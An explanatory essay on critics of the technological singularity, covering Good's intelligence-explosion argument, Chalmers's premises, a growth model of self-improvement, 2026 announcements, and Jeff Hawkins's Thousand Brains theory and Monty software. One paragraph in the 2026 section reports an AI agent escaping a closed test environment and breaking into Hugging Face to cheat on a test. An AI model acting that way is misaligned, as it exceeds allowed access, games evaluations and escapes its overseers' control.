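# Critics of the singularity: Jeff Hawkins, Jaron Lanier and their arguments about the nature of intelligence

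## What an intelligence explosion is and why people forecast one

The technological singularity is a forecast period in which machine intelligence passes the human level and technology changes too fast for people to understand or control. Jeff Hawkins and Jaron Lanier both reject this forecast, for quite different reasons. Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer company Palm and then turned to studying the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Lanier is a computer scientist and essayist who helped develop virtual reality in the 1980s.

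Critics of the singularity reject different claims depending on who is forecasting. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the word, including a rate of progress that becomes literally infinite, which few if any people find plausible. Three meanings dominate. The mathematician Irving John Good described a feedback loop, the novelist Vernor Vinge a limit on prediction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil a curve. People who argue about the singularity often switch between these meanings, but an objection that refutes Kurzweil's curve may not apply to Good's loop.

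### Three claims under one name

Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published his version in 1965. Suppose someone builds a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so the machine can design a better machine than people could, and that one can design a better one still. Human intelligence soon falls far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The process is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI does the work that makes the next AI better. The result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine before the end of the twentieth century.

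Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, adopted Good's loop but drew a different conclusion from it. Vinge, who taught mathematics and wrote science fiction, had noticed that writers who seriously tried to work out what technology will do felt "an opaque wall across the future". Their most careful extrapolations now led to something unknowable, and soon. A novelist can describe a galactic empire of humans, but cannot write down the thoughts of a mind far beyond the novelist's own. Vinge therefore called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He compared it with the rise of humankind. Animals adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people run "what if" experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such experiments faster still would open a similar gap between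 themselves and us.

Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, basing this on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also described how he might be wrong. Single neurons might compute far more than most people believed, in which case the computers of 1992 could be ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. The runaway would then never start, and a sign of this would be hardware progress levelling off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. The critics have related concerns, since Hawkins studies what neurons do and Lanier complains of complexity that designers cannot master. Vinge also distinguished a mind's speed from its quality. He called a human-like mind running very fast "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that a dog's mind would ever arrive at a human insight, however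 fast it ran.

Kurzweil bases his forecast of superintelligence on a different argument, which he calls the "law of accelerating returns". In Sandberg's summary, people use the products of one stage of technology to make the next, so progress compounds. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also put more resources into it, which raises the rate of compounding. Any particular method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil expects a new method to replace it each time and continue the growth. He treats this process as a continuation of biological evolution.

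The best evidence for this picture is Moore's law, the rule of thumb that computer capacity doubles about every 18 months. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who describes himself as a singularity sceptic, calculates in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that some fifty years of this growth make 33 doublings, or roughly a ten-billion-fold increase. Kurzweil used curves like this one to set the dates in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives those dates as about 2029 for human-level AI and about 2045 for the merging of people with computers. Kurzweil reaffirmed both in 2024.

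These claims are hard to reconcile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman machines, whereas nobody can do so if Vinge is right, and the trend should turn sharply upwards at that point if Good is right. *Against the singularity hypothesis*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, provides three useful questions for telling such forecasts apart: which quantity is supposed to grow, whether its growth speeds up, and what break in human history follows. For Good, the quantity is machine intelligence, and for Kurzweil it is the power and cheapness of technology, above all of computing. Vinge is mostly concerned with the break. Hawkins disputes that intelligence can grow in the way Good describes, while Lanier disputes that growth in computing power leads to any such growth in intelligence.

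### Good's argument, premise by premise

Good's argument takes up a single paragraph, which later writers tend to quote whole. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

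Step 3 is fairly safe. If people could build the first machine, a better designer than people should be able to improve on it. The word "unquestionably" in step 4 is harder to justify, because a machine that can design a better one might improve on itself only slightly or take a long time to do it. Suppose the first machine makes a successor 10 per cent more capable, the successor makes one 5 per cent more capable than itself, the next improvement is 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good requires, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent more capable than the first. An explosion requires the designers to get better faster than the design problem gets harder, and Good gave no argument that they would.

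Hawkins disputes step 4. Lanier would reject step 1 because it puts a person and a program on the same scale, a comparison he thinks is a mistake. Neither objects much to step 2.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and that its designers will first need to understand more about the brain, thought, or both. He expected the first such machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and Hawkins could agree with most of these claims.

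The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that each gap shows. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote AI for a system of human-level intelligence, AI+ for one above the human level, and AI++ for one far above it, which is to say a superintelligence. His version goes:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
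4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". A nuclear war would be a defeater, as would a decision by people or the machines to stop. Chalmers also kept the timing loose, and "before long" could mean within centuries. He defended the general form of the forecast without adopting Kurzweil's dates.

Chalmers offered two independent arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce something equal to it. Premise 2 depends on an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that people can readily improve so that it produces more intelligent ones. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but nobody can extend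 that method to produce greater intelligence. Programming looks more promising because, according to *Extensibility argument for greater-than-human intelligence*, a summary on the forum LessWrong, all known software seems improvable.

The argument for an explosion depends on premise 3, because premises 1 and 2 can both be true without an explosion following. Chalmers supported premise 3 with what he called a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, each generation improves on the last by at least the same proportion, so the shrinking series of 10, 5 and 2.5 per cent cannot occur.

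On this layout, Lanier denies premise 1, and his low opinion of software also counts against premise 2. Hawkins accepts premise 1, because he expects people to build intelligent machines once they understand the brain, but he denies premise 3. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci made a more general complaint after hearing Chalmers give the argument as a talk, in a piece carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He objected that extrapolating a trend is safe only when one understands its causes, and that nobody understands the causes of intelligence. When Pigliucci raised this with him afterward, Chalmers denied having used the word "extrapolation", though several colleagues told Pigliucci that he had, more than once. None of the three premises in the written argument extrapolates a trend, but the proportionality thesis is still a claim about how intelligence behaves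 at levels that no one has observed.

### A model of the loop

A pair of equations makes the condition for an explosion exact. Let R stand for all the research that has gone into AI software so far, and S for the quality of that software:

S = R^r

rate of growth of R = S

The returns to research, r, is the number of times software quality S doubles when total research effort R doubles. If r = 2, doubling R makes the software four times as good. The second equation describes Good's feedback loop. AI does the research, so AI that is twice as good adds to R twice as fast.

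Suppose the first doubling of S takes 12 months. With r = 2, S doubles whenever R grows by a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2), so each doubling requires 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AI doing that research is now twice as good and works twice as fast, so the second doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long as the first, which is 8.5 months. With r = 1, each doubling requires twice as much new research and the work goes twice as fast, so the doubling time stays the same. With r = 0.5, each doubling requires four times as much new research but the work goes only twice as fast, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

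| Doubling of S | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| Total time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | 40 months | 10 years | just over 1,000 years |

In the r = 2 column, the times shrink so quickly that even an endless series of them adds up to only about 41 months. Taken literally, this means software quality becomes infinite on that date. The r = 1 column is ordinary exponential growth. In the r = 0.5 column, the AI still improves itself and each improvement still helps with the next, but there is no explosion. An explosion therefore requires a feedback loop that returns more than it consumes.

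The boundary at 1 is sharp, since even at r = 1.1 the series converges, after roughly 16 years. Sandberg finds the same boundary in a family of economic growth models in which the growth of knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to some exponent. If the exponent is above 1, the equations reach infinity at a finite date; at exactly 1, they give steady exponential growth; below 1, the growth rate declines. He concludes that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth.

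Felten opened his post for Princeton CITP with the objection that no physical quantity becomes infinite. A literal singularity requires the doubling time to shrink to zero, and he could think of virtually nothing in nature or society that grows faster than exponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments. He wrote that human population once grew at 0.001 per cent a year, then at 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 per cent, which is faster than exponential. Growth rates must stop rising somewhere, but if economic growth reached 10 or 100 per cent a year before it slowed, most people would call that a singularity.

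Christiano's argument is stronger, because the forecast doesn't depend on growth reaching infinity. Four doublings in the r = 2 column make software sixteen times as good in 31 months, which would be startling enough. But his example also shows that a real feedback loop can stop for a reason the model omits. The economist Michael Kremer modelled the history of population as a loop in which more people produce more inventions and more inventions feed more people. His equations, which Sandberg reviews, reach infinity at a finite date. The loop had operated for a very long time, but actual population growth left that path in the 1970s, when families began having fewer children.

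The AI model also omits things. It treats r as constant, assumes that AI does all of the research, and has no terms for computing power or for the months an experiment may take however clever the experimenter is. Hawkins's argument against an intelligence explosion is especially relevant to that last omission. The actual value of r has to be measured and cannot be determined from Good's or Chalmers's reasoning.

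### How present models learn

When forecasters speak of AI software today, they mostly mean large language models, and both critics have particular objections to how these work. A language model is a neural network, made of many simple arithmetic units whose connections carry billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random. A training program feeds the network a stretch of text, and the network outputs a probability for every word or piece of a word that might come next. The program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the text that did come next more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words.

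The network learns whatever helps it guess the text, without anyone programming in rules of grammar or facts about the world. Grammar helps a great deal, as does knowing that Paris is in France. Some grasp of physics helps when the text is a worked solution in a physics textbook. One of Hawkins's main disagreements with the companies that build these systems is over whether what the network learns amounts to a world model, an internal representation of how things are arranged and behave that a system uses to predict and plan.

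After this stage, a network continues text rather than answering questions or completing tasks. Developers therefore train it further, partly on examples of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Depending on the task, the score may reflect human raters' preferences, or a computer may calculate it by checking whether a program passes its tests or a proof is valid. Automatic checking lets a model practise on millions of problems without human supervision, which helps explain why models have improved so quickly at mathematics and programming. The parameters then usually stay fixed while people use the model. It can keep notes and read its own earlier output, but its network, unlike a brain, does not keep learning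 as it works.

Scaling means giving the same kind of training more computing power, more data and more parameters. It is attractive because its results are predictable. As long as the three grow in step, the error in guessing the next word falls along a smooth curve, and each tenfold increase in computing power cuts it by about the same proportion. Each further cut of that size therefore takes ten times as much computing power as the last.

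Scaling consists of people buying more computers, so it is not an intelligence explosion. The loop in Good's argument begins to close only when models do AI research themselves, writing the training code, setting the practice problems, and proposing and running the experiments. Many forecasters combine the two ideas. They expect scaling to produce a model good enough to do AI research, after which the value of r determines what happens. Good guessed right about the neural circuitry. His expectation that designers would first have to understand the brain has held up less well, because developers built language models without that understanding. Hawkins, however, thinks the lack of that understanding shows that what they have built is not yet intelligent.

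### The announcements of 2026

In 2026 several people who build AI, or whose business depends on it, announced that the singularity had begun, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a podcast in July that "we're now, like, in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) explained this as a claim that AI can now improve itself, which would be Good's loop, but Altman doesn't mention self-improvement in the remarks it quoted. He gave a fuller account in a June 2025 blog post, "The Gentle Singularity", which described a gradual transformation in which each new capability soon becomes routine. Quiroz-Gutierrez contrasts this with Kurzweil's account, which ends in an unmistakable break. Altman's reasoning is still closest to Kurzweil's, in that improvement compounds along a curve and no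 single machine sets it off.

Altman's timing drew attention because, days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that an agent running on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. Brian Jackson, a research director at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this was not a singularity, because the models were pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could still shut them down. In a real singularity, in his view, AI would set its own goals and sustain itself. That is a stricter standard than Good's, which a machine could meet by designing its successor on human instructions.

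Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, wrote to investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January, though they conceded that the term was "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Their evidence, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Welcome to the singularity*, was that incorporations through Stripe's service for new companies had more than doubled, sign-ups had risen 50 per cent in a year, and the median new customer was earning 50 per cent more than the previous year's newcomers had at the same stage. This is a fairly mild case of accelerating change, which is Kurzweil's sense of the singularity. It shows that AI tools help people start firms, but has no direct bearing on whether AI is improving AI. Elon Musk, who had said in January that "we have entered the singularity", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who put humanity "in the foothills",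 did not make clear which sense they meant.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made the most careful case that the singularity has begun, in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's October meeting in Bangkok. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, defines the singularity as AI speeding up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep pace, and says that 2026 brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun". Although he quotes Vinge at length, Clark mostly argues for accelerating change. His evidence is about pace: AI solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and models that operate laboratory equipment. Vinge's own essay makes superhuman intelligence the essence of the event, and warns that without it fast progress would bring only a glut of technical riches.

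Vinge's sense does fit one field, mathematics, where results have arrived faster than experts can absorb them. Earlier that October, OpenAI had posted 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems. According to Kahn, mathematicians may need months or even years to work through the proofs and understand them.

Clark also touched on Good's loop, saying that AI is contributing to its own development and that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But the growth model depends on S, the quality of the resulting AI, and ten times as much code could raise S a great deal or hardly at all.

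*Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) describes a podcast released on 6 December in which Altman now put the singularity in the future, placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity". This time he did speak of recursive self-improvement. He compared it to a button that people have yet to press fully, and said he was not highly confident that nothing would go wrong if they did. He wanted governments to limit how far the intelligence of models may run ahead of people's, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future". Vinge had described the same danger of an unpredictable future, and Good had described self-improving machines as the cause.

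## Hawkins's theory of how the brain produces intelligence

Hawkins's main question is how a machine could outdo people at intellectual tasks. Good's argument requires such a machine but does not specify how it would work. Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he believes that the neocortex learns its model by one particular method, which engineers could copy but mostly have not tried to. His objections to the singularity and his low opinion of current AI systems both follow from this theory.

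### From handheld computers to the neocortex

Hawkins trained as an electrical engineer at Cornell and joined GRiD Systems, a maker of portable computers, in 1982. Four years later he enrolled in biophysics at the University of California, Berkeley, which rejected his proposal for a doctorate on a theory of the neocortex. He returned to GRiD, where he led the development of one of the first tablet computers, then founded two handheld computer companies, Palm in 1992 and Handspring in 1998.

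In 2002, after two decades in which established institutions had shown little interest in his ideas, Hawkins founded his own, the Redwood Neuroscience Institute. He published *On Intelligence*, written with the journalist Sandra Blakeslee, in 2004. The next year he started a company, Numenta, with Dileep George and Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, to work out how the neocortex operates and build software that works the same way. His second book on the subject, *A Thousand Brains*, came out in 2021. The Thousand Brains Project, a non-profit partly funded by the Gates Foundation, now develops the theory and the software.

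### One circuit, copied many times

Hawkins starts from a proposal by the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s Mountcastle lowered electrodes into the part of a cat's neocortex that handles touch. He found that neurons stacked above one another responded to the same patch of skin, while neurons a short way to the side responded to a different patch. A vertical group of this kind is called a cortical column. Columns in the regions for sight, hearing and language have similar layers, cells and wiring, and in 1978 Mountcastle suggested that this is because they all do the same job. In his view, a visual region processes sight because its input comes from the eyes, and it would process sound if its input came from the ears.

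A single learning method would make intelligence far easier to understand. Researchers would not have to explain separately how the brain parses a sentence and how it ties a shoelace, because both abilities would come from applying that method to different inputs. An engineer who found out what one cortical column does could build the rest by copying it.

*On Intelligence* was Hawkins's first account of what that common job is. He called it the memory-prediction framework. A neuron needs several milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a cat in a photograph in about half a second, so the signal can pass through a chain of only about a hundred neurons on the way. No conventional program could recognise a cat in a hundred steps. Hawkins concluded that the brain doesn't compute the answer but retrieves it from memory. (The argument is weaker than it looks. Artificial neural networks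 now recognise cats in a few dozen layers, each of which does a great deal of arithmetic at once, so the hundred-step limit rules out long serial programs but not networks.)

In Hawkins's 2004 account, the neocortex stores sequences of patterns without incidental detail, which is why people can recognise a tune in any key. Part of a sequence calls up the rest, which the neocortex uses to predict what the senses will detect next. Hawkins asked readers to imagine that someone had secretly moved their front doorknob by an inch. They would notice at once on reaching for it, although they hadn't been thinking about it. He concluded that some part of the brain must have been predicting the knob's position, along with the door's weight and the sound of its hinges. He took understanding to be this constant, mostly unconscious prediction. He considered behaviour a poor test of it, since a person lying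 still in the dark can be thinking intelligently.

### Reference frames

The framework lacked an account of movement. Most of what reaches the senses changes because the eyes or hands have moved, and predicting what a fingertip will feel next requires knowing where on the object it is about to land. Hawkins reached this idea in 2016, and it became central to *A Thousand Brains*. He now argued that each column must have a reference frame, a system of coordinates attached to an object. The column uses this frame to store the object's features by location, much as a map records what stands at each grid square.

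*The Thousand Brains Theory 2.0* (Hawkins, Leadholm and Clay, 2025, revised August 2026) describes the current version of the circuit. A column receives information about what its small patch of skin or retina is sensing and how that patch is moving. Cells in one layer of the column represent the feature being sensed, such as an edge, and cells in a deeper layer represent the patch's location on the object. When the patch moves, the column updates the location by adding the movement to it. The column learns by forming connections between the two layers that bind each feature to its location. A third group of cells combines the successive pairs of features and locations into a single signal that represents the object and stays the same while, for example, a finger moves over it.

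A single cortical column can learn a model of a whole cup, although it receives input from only a fingertip-sized area at a time. This differs greatly from the standard picture, in which low regions of the neocortex detect edges, higher regions assemble the edges into shapes, and only the top recognises an object. Hawkins estimates that there are about 150,000 columns, one for each square millimetre of cortex. He and his colleagues now give widths of 0.3 to 0.6 millimetres, which would mean several times as many columns, but the theory doesn't depend on the total. Thousands of columns, some for touch and some for sight, each hold their own model of a familiar object, and these are the "thousand brains" of the title.

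### A hand in a box

Suppose someone knows only five objects: a coffee cup, a soup can, a bottle, a bowl and a teapot. They reach into a closed box that contains a coffee cup, touch it with one finger and feel a smooth, upright, curved wall. The column for that fingertip narrows the possibilities to a cup, can or bottle. Each possibility also includes a location on the object, so "cup, near the bottom" and "cup, near the top" are separate possibilities.

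The finger slides up three centimetres and still feels wall. All three objects remain possible, but the column drops every entry that had put the finger close to the top, because the wall should have ended by now. After another three centimetres, the finger reaches a thin, open rim. Neither the can nor the bottle has one there, so the cup is the only remaining possibility.

Three fingers can do this without moving at all.

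| Finger | What it feels | Objects on its column's list |
|---|---|---|
| Thumb | Smooth, upright wall | Cup, can, bottle |
| Index | Thin, open rim | Cup, bowl |
| Middle | Narrow, curved bar | Cup, teapot |

No finger has enough information alone. But long-range connections link columns that have sensed the same objects together in the past, so a column whose list includes the cup strengthens "cup" in the others. The cup is the only object on all three lists, so the columns settle on it. Hawkins calls this voting, and it explains how a person recognises a cup in one grasp or one glance. It also gives a purpose to the direct connections between primary regions for touch, sight and hearing, which puzzle anatomists. If those regions detected only edges and tones, the connections would be of little use, since an edge under the finger predicts no particular sound. But a touch column that represents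 a whole cup can help a visual column recognise it.

### From cups to concepts

Most objects are made up of other objects, such as a cup with a logo on it. Hawkins and his co-authors argue that a column in a higher region represents the cup, a column in a lower region represents the logo, and the connections between them record, point by point, which part of the logo belongs on which part of the cup. The connections need this detail because a logo may bend in the middle or swell towards one end, which a single stored position, angle and size for the whole logo could not capture. Two regions are enough to handle many levels of nesting because what they represent can change as attention shifts. When a person looks at a dog, the higher region may represent the dog and the lower one its head. A moment later, the higher region may represent the head and the lower one an eye.

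*A Thousand Brains* extends the theory to abstract thought. If every column works alike, the columns that handle history or mathematics must also store what they know at locations in reference frames, and thinking must be a kind of movement between those locations. The choice of frame affects which thoughts come easily. Arranging historical events along a timeline makes it easier to see what might have caused what, while arranging them on a map makes it easier to see which ones happened near each other. For a mathematician, equations are the locations, and operations such as multiplying both sides are the movements between them. Hawkins thinks expertise largely consists of finding a good frame for one's subject.

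The theory's explanation of abstract concepts is its least developed part. For a cup, physical space provides the coordinates and muscles provide the movements, but nobody has said what the coordinates of a concept such as democracy are, or how a cortical column would discover them.

Hawkins's theory does have some experimental support. Grid cells, which neuroscientists first found in rats, fire whenever the animal crosses one of a set of regularly spaced points, and so keep track of where it is. They lie in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, and Hawkins proposes that the neocortex contains similar cells. In 2016 Alexandra Constantinescu and colleagues taught people to navigate an imaginary space of cartoon birds, in which one dimension was the length of the neck and the other the length of the legs. As the volunteers pictured a bird changing shape, brain scans showed the pattern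 that grid cells produce when a person moves through a real place. Parts of the frontal lobe were among the areas that showed it. However, the experimenters had designed the space with two clear dimensions, and a concept like democracy doesn't have these.

### What the neuroscience supports

The evidence that the neocortex is uniform is mostly circumstantial. The neocortex grew quickly in human ancestors, over a few million years, which is long enough for evolution to add copies of an existing circuit but perhaps too short to produce many new ones. People can program computers, which no ancestor needed to do, so at least part of how the neocortex works must be general. In people blind from birth, regions that would have handled sight take on other work, including reading Braille. Experimenters have also rerouted signals from a ferret's eyes into what would have become its auditory cortex,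 and the animal could see with it, though less sharply than normal.

The cortex is not completely uniform, however. Hawkins acknowledges that its regions differ in their proportions of cell types and that a few contain a type others lack. The ferrets' loss of sharpness suggests that some of these differences matter. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams argued in 2005 that nobody had shown what columns are for. They noted that some squirrel monkeys have a kind of column in their visual cortex that others lack, yet both groups see equally well. Those columns sort signals from the left and right eyes, so the monkeys don't refute Mountcastle's proposal, but they do show that a visible column need not be a working unit.

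The evidence for reference frames is indirect. Experimenters have found grid-like signals in several parts of the neocortex, using brain scans and, in a few cases, recordings from single cells. The closest match to the theory is a 2025 experiment by Linda Yu and colleagues, in which signals in the parietal cortex encoded the positions of coloured circles within a larger object. Hawkins and colleagues emphasise this result but acknowledge that there is still no conclusive evidence of such frames in every column, or of grid cells in the layer where they expect them. They attribute this to the difficulty of the experiments, which require recording from many cells in the deepest layers for minutes at a time while an awake animal handles a familiar object.

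They also write that a failure to find grid cells would not disprove the theory's main claims, because the neocortex might build its frames in some other way. The case for the frames therefore rests largely on the logical argument that columns predict what they will sense after a movement, and it is unclear how they could do so without tracking location. This argument shows that information about location must reach the neocortex, but not that every column contains an explicit set of coordinates, since a network might learn to make the same predictions with location information spread irregularly across many cells.

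Hawkins's division of the brain has drawn more criticism. He contrasts the neocortex, or "new brain", with an "old brain" that people share with reptiles, and calls the neocortex the organ of intelligence. He writes that a crocodile cares for its young and finds its way about but has nothing close to human intelligence. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario and colleagues attacked this division, which they found in many psychology textbooks. All vertebrates have the same main divisions of the brain, which each lineage has modified, so evolution did not lay a new brain over an old one. The neocortex is the mammalian form of a structure called the pallium, which crocodiles also have. The pallium of some birds supports tool use and planning despite its quite different layout.

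Thinking also involves structures outside the neocortex. The hippocampus forms new memories, the basal ganglia help select actions and probably thoughts, and the thalamus has two-way connections with the whole neocortex. The cerebellum and thalamus also grew greatly in human evolution. Sympathetic readers respond by separating structures that learn from experience, which include the neocortex, the hippocampus and much of the basal ganglia, from structures such as the brainstem, whose responses are largely determined by genes. This keeps Hawkins's central idea of a general learning system that starts out knowing little, but gives up the claims that the system is new and that it consists of the neocortex alone. The division also matters to his dispute with people who fear AI, because he uses it to argue that an intelligent machine need not have goals of its own.

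Hawkins has moved some way towards his critics on the thalamus. The conventional view is that most of its cells simply relay signals from the senses. In the 2025 paper, Hawkins and his co-authors suggest that these cells rotate the signals first. When a reader tilts their head by 20 degrees, the letters land on the retina at an unfamiliar angle, yet the page does not seem to turn and reading is no harder. Something must correct for the tilt, and they propose that each relay cell has several inputs and passes on the one that fits the current angle. They cite recordings from monkeys in tilting chairs, in which some cells in the first visual region kept responding to an edge at the same angle in the world, however far the chair tipped. Under this version of the theory, a machine that copied only the neocortex would fail to recognise a tilted cup.

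### Monty, the software

The Thousand Brains Project has built a program based on the theory and named it Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025), by Leadholm, Clay, Hawkins and colleagues, reports the first published measurements of what Monty can do.

Monty's counterpart to a column is a learning module. Its model of an object is a list of points, each with a location, the direction in which the surface faces there, and features such as colour. To recognise something, the module keeps thousands of hypotheses, each of which names an object, a rotation of that object and a location on it, along with a score for the evidence so far. After every movement it updates each hypothesis by

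new location = old location + R⁻¹ × movement

where R is the rotation that the hypothesis assumes. Multiplying by its inverse turns a movement in the room into a movement on the object. If the sensor rises five centimetres and the hypothesis is that a mug is standing upright, the module looks five centimetres further up the mug in its model. If the hypothesis is that the mug is lying on its side, it looks five centimetres across. It then compares what the sensor reports with what the model has stored near that point. A surface that faces the right way raises the score, and one that faces the wrong way lowers it. A matching colour can raise the score but a wrong colour can't lower it, so shape counts for more.

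Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If a mug is its most likely hypothesis and a soup can its second, it lines up the two models and moves the sensor to the part of the mug's handle that is farthest from any part of the can. Its voting is stricter than in the three-finger version. Before one module passes its hypotheses to another, it shifts them by the distance between the two modules' sensors, so a rim and a handle count as evidence for a mug only if they are the right distance apart.

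Monty's task was to identify 77 simulated household objects and determine each one's orientation. It sensed one object at a time through a 64-by-64-pixel patch that also measured depth. During learning, it sensed each object in 14 orientations, and the experimenters supplied the object's name and true orientation.

| Test condition | Objects identified correctly | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
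| Orientations from training | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise added to the sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object turned blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The last result is the most striking, because image-recognition networks tend to rely on texture and colour, and a person would find many of these objects hard to tell apart if they were all blue.

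Leadholm and colleagues compared Monty with a vision transformer, an image network of the same general design as a language model. After one view of each object, Monty identified about half of them and a transformer trained from scratch identified about 30 per cent. Random guessing would score 1.3 per cent. With eight views, Monty reached 88 per cent. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million other pictures matched Monty at naming objects but did much worse at judging their orientation. The gap widened when the systems learned the objects one after another. Training on each new object changed weights throughout the transformer and erased much of what it had learned about earlier ones, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. Monty added points to one model and left the others unchanged, so its accuracy fell only slightly over the 77 objects.

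By the same paper's count, the pretrained transformer needed about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations to learn as Monty did. Most of the transformer's operations went into training on those 14 million pictures, which cover more than 21,000 categories and prepare a network for many tasks besides this one, whereas Monty learned 77 objects. Monty's designers also gave it three-dimensional coordinates and the rules for rotating them, which the transformer had to learn. That is fair if the brain has them built in, but the comparison tests how useful that assumption is for this task and gives little evidence about whether a column works that way. The forgetting test likewise did not allow rehearsal of old examples, a common remedy for forgetting in networks.

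*Major Milestone Alert*, the Thousand Brains Project's post announcing the paper, claimed that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers", but the paper says that it did not set out to show that Monty is better than every other learning system.

Monty is a long way from general intelligence, the ability to learn and perform a wide range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones. Leadholm and colleagues say they have yet to tackle problems such as objects that move, objects made of other objects, and actions that change the world. Language and reasoning are even further off. They designed Monty to learn without labels but did not test it that way. The computation needed to recognise something also grows in proportion to the number of objects Monty has learned, which is manageable with 77 objects but would not be at a human scale unless its models of objects could share parts.

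Progress since then has been mostly theoretical. The Thousand Brains Project's *Object Behaviors* proposes a second reference frame to represent changes in an object, so that Monty could learn how a stapler opens and recognise the same motion in an object it had never seen. The software so far handles only static shapes. In *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026), a January meeting, the project's team debated whether to write up its work on objects made of other objects or spend the time developing Monty. By April the team was discussing how to apply Monty to medical ultrasound, which suits a system that learns by moving a sensor over a surface.

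An outside paper, *Temporal Coding as a Substrate for Sensorimotor Object Inference* (2026), found a limitation in how Monty adds up evidence. A sensor that crosses a flat region, a curve and an edge ends with the same feature total whether it moves from left to right or right to left, so the total doesn't record their order. This hardly matters for a cup, which is the same from either end. It would matter a good deal for behaviours, because a stapler passes through the same shapes in opposite orders when it opens and closes.

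### Why Hawkins thinks deep learning is not intelligent

In chapter 8 of *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins argues that present AI, by which he means deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), is not intelligent. He judges a system by how it learns and stores knowledge, not by how well it performs a task. A program that plays Go better than any person can do nothing else, while a five-year-old who plays badly can learn almost anything. He lists four things the brain does that an intelligent machine would also have to do.

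Hawkins argues that an intelligent machine must learn continuously, as people do and present networks mostly do not. It must learn by moving, because no one can take in a house, or even a cup, from a single viewpoint. It must have many models of each thing, so that losing some does little harm and information from sight and touch can be combined. It must also store knowledge in reference frames, and Hawkins considers the lack of these the most serious failing of present networks. Early AI researchers tried to write down everyday knowledge as rules and gave up because there was no end to the rules. Deep learning avoided the problem by training on huge numbers of examples, but Hawkins thinks the problem remains unsolved. A network can label a picture "cat" without representing the cat's hidden back, which a brain's model of a cat includes.

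Hawkins's group has kept to this position as neural networks have grown. Leadholm and colleagues argue that language models learn in the wrong order. A child first learns the shapes of things by handling them, then attaches words to what it knows. Developers start with more text than any child could hear and try to add the physical world later. Leadholm and colleagues also doubt that the brain could learn as these networks do, by calculating how every connection contributed to an error, because neurons seem to adjust only to nearby activity.

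Hawkins's claims differ in how strongly they count against large language models. His definition of intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world does not exclude them, because it doesn't specify how a system must learn or store that model. The 2004 framework excludes them even less, because it made prediction the essence of understanding, and language models are trained by prediction. The four requirements do exclude most present systems, but Hawkins derives them from the only example he can examine, the brain, which may have features that intelligence doesn't need.

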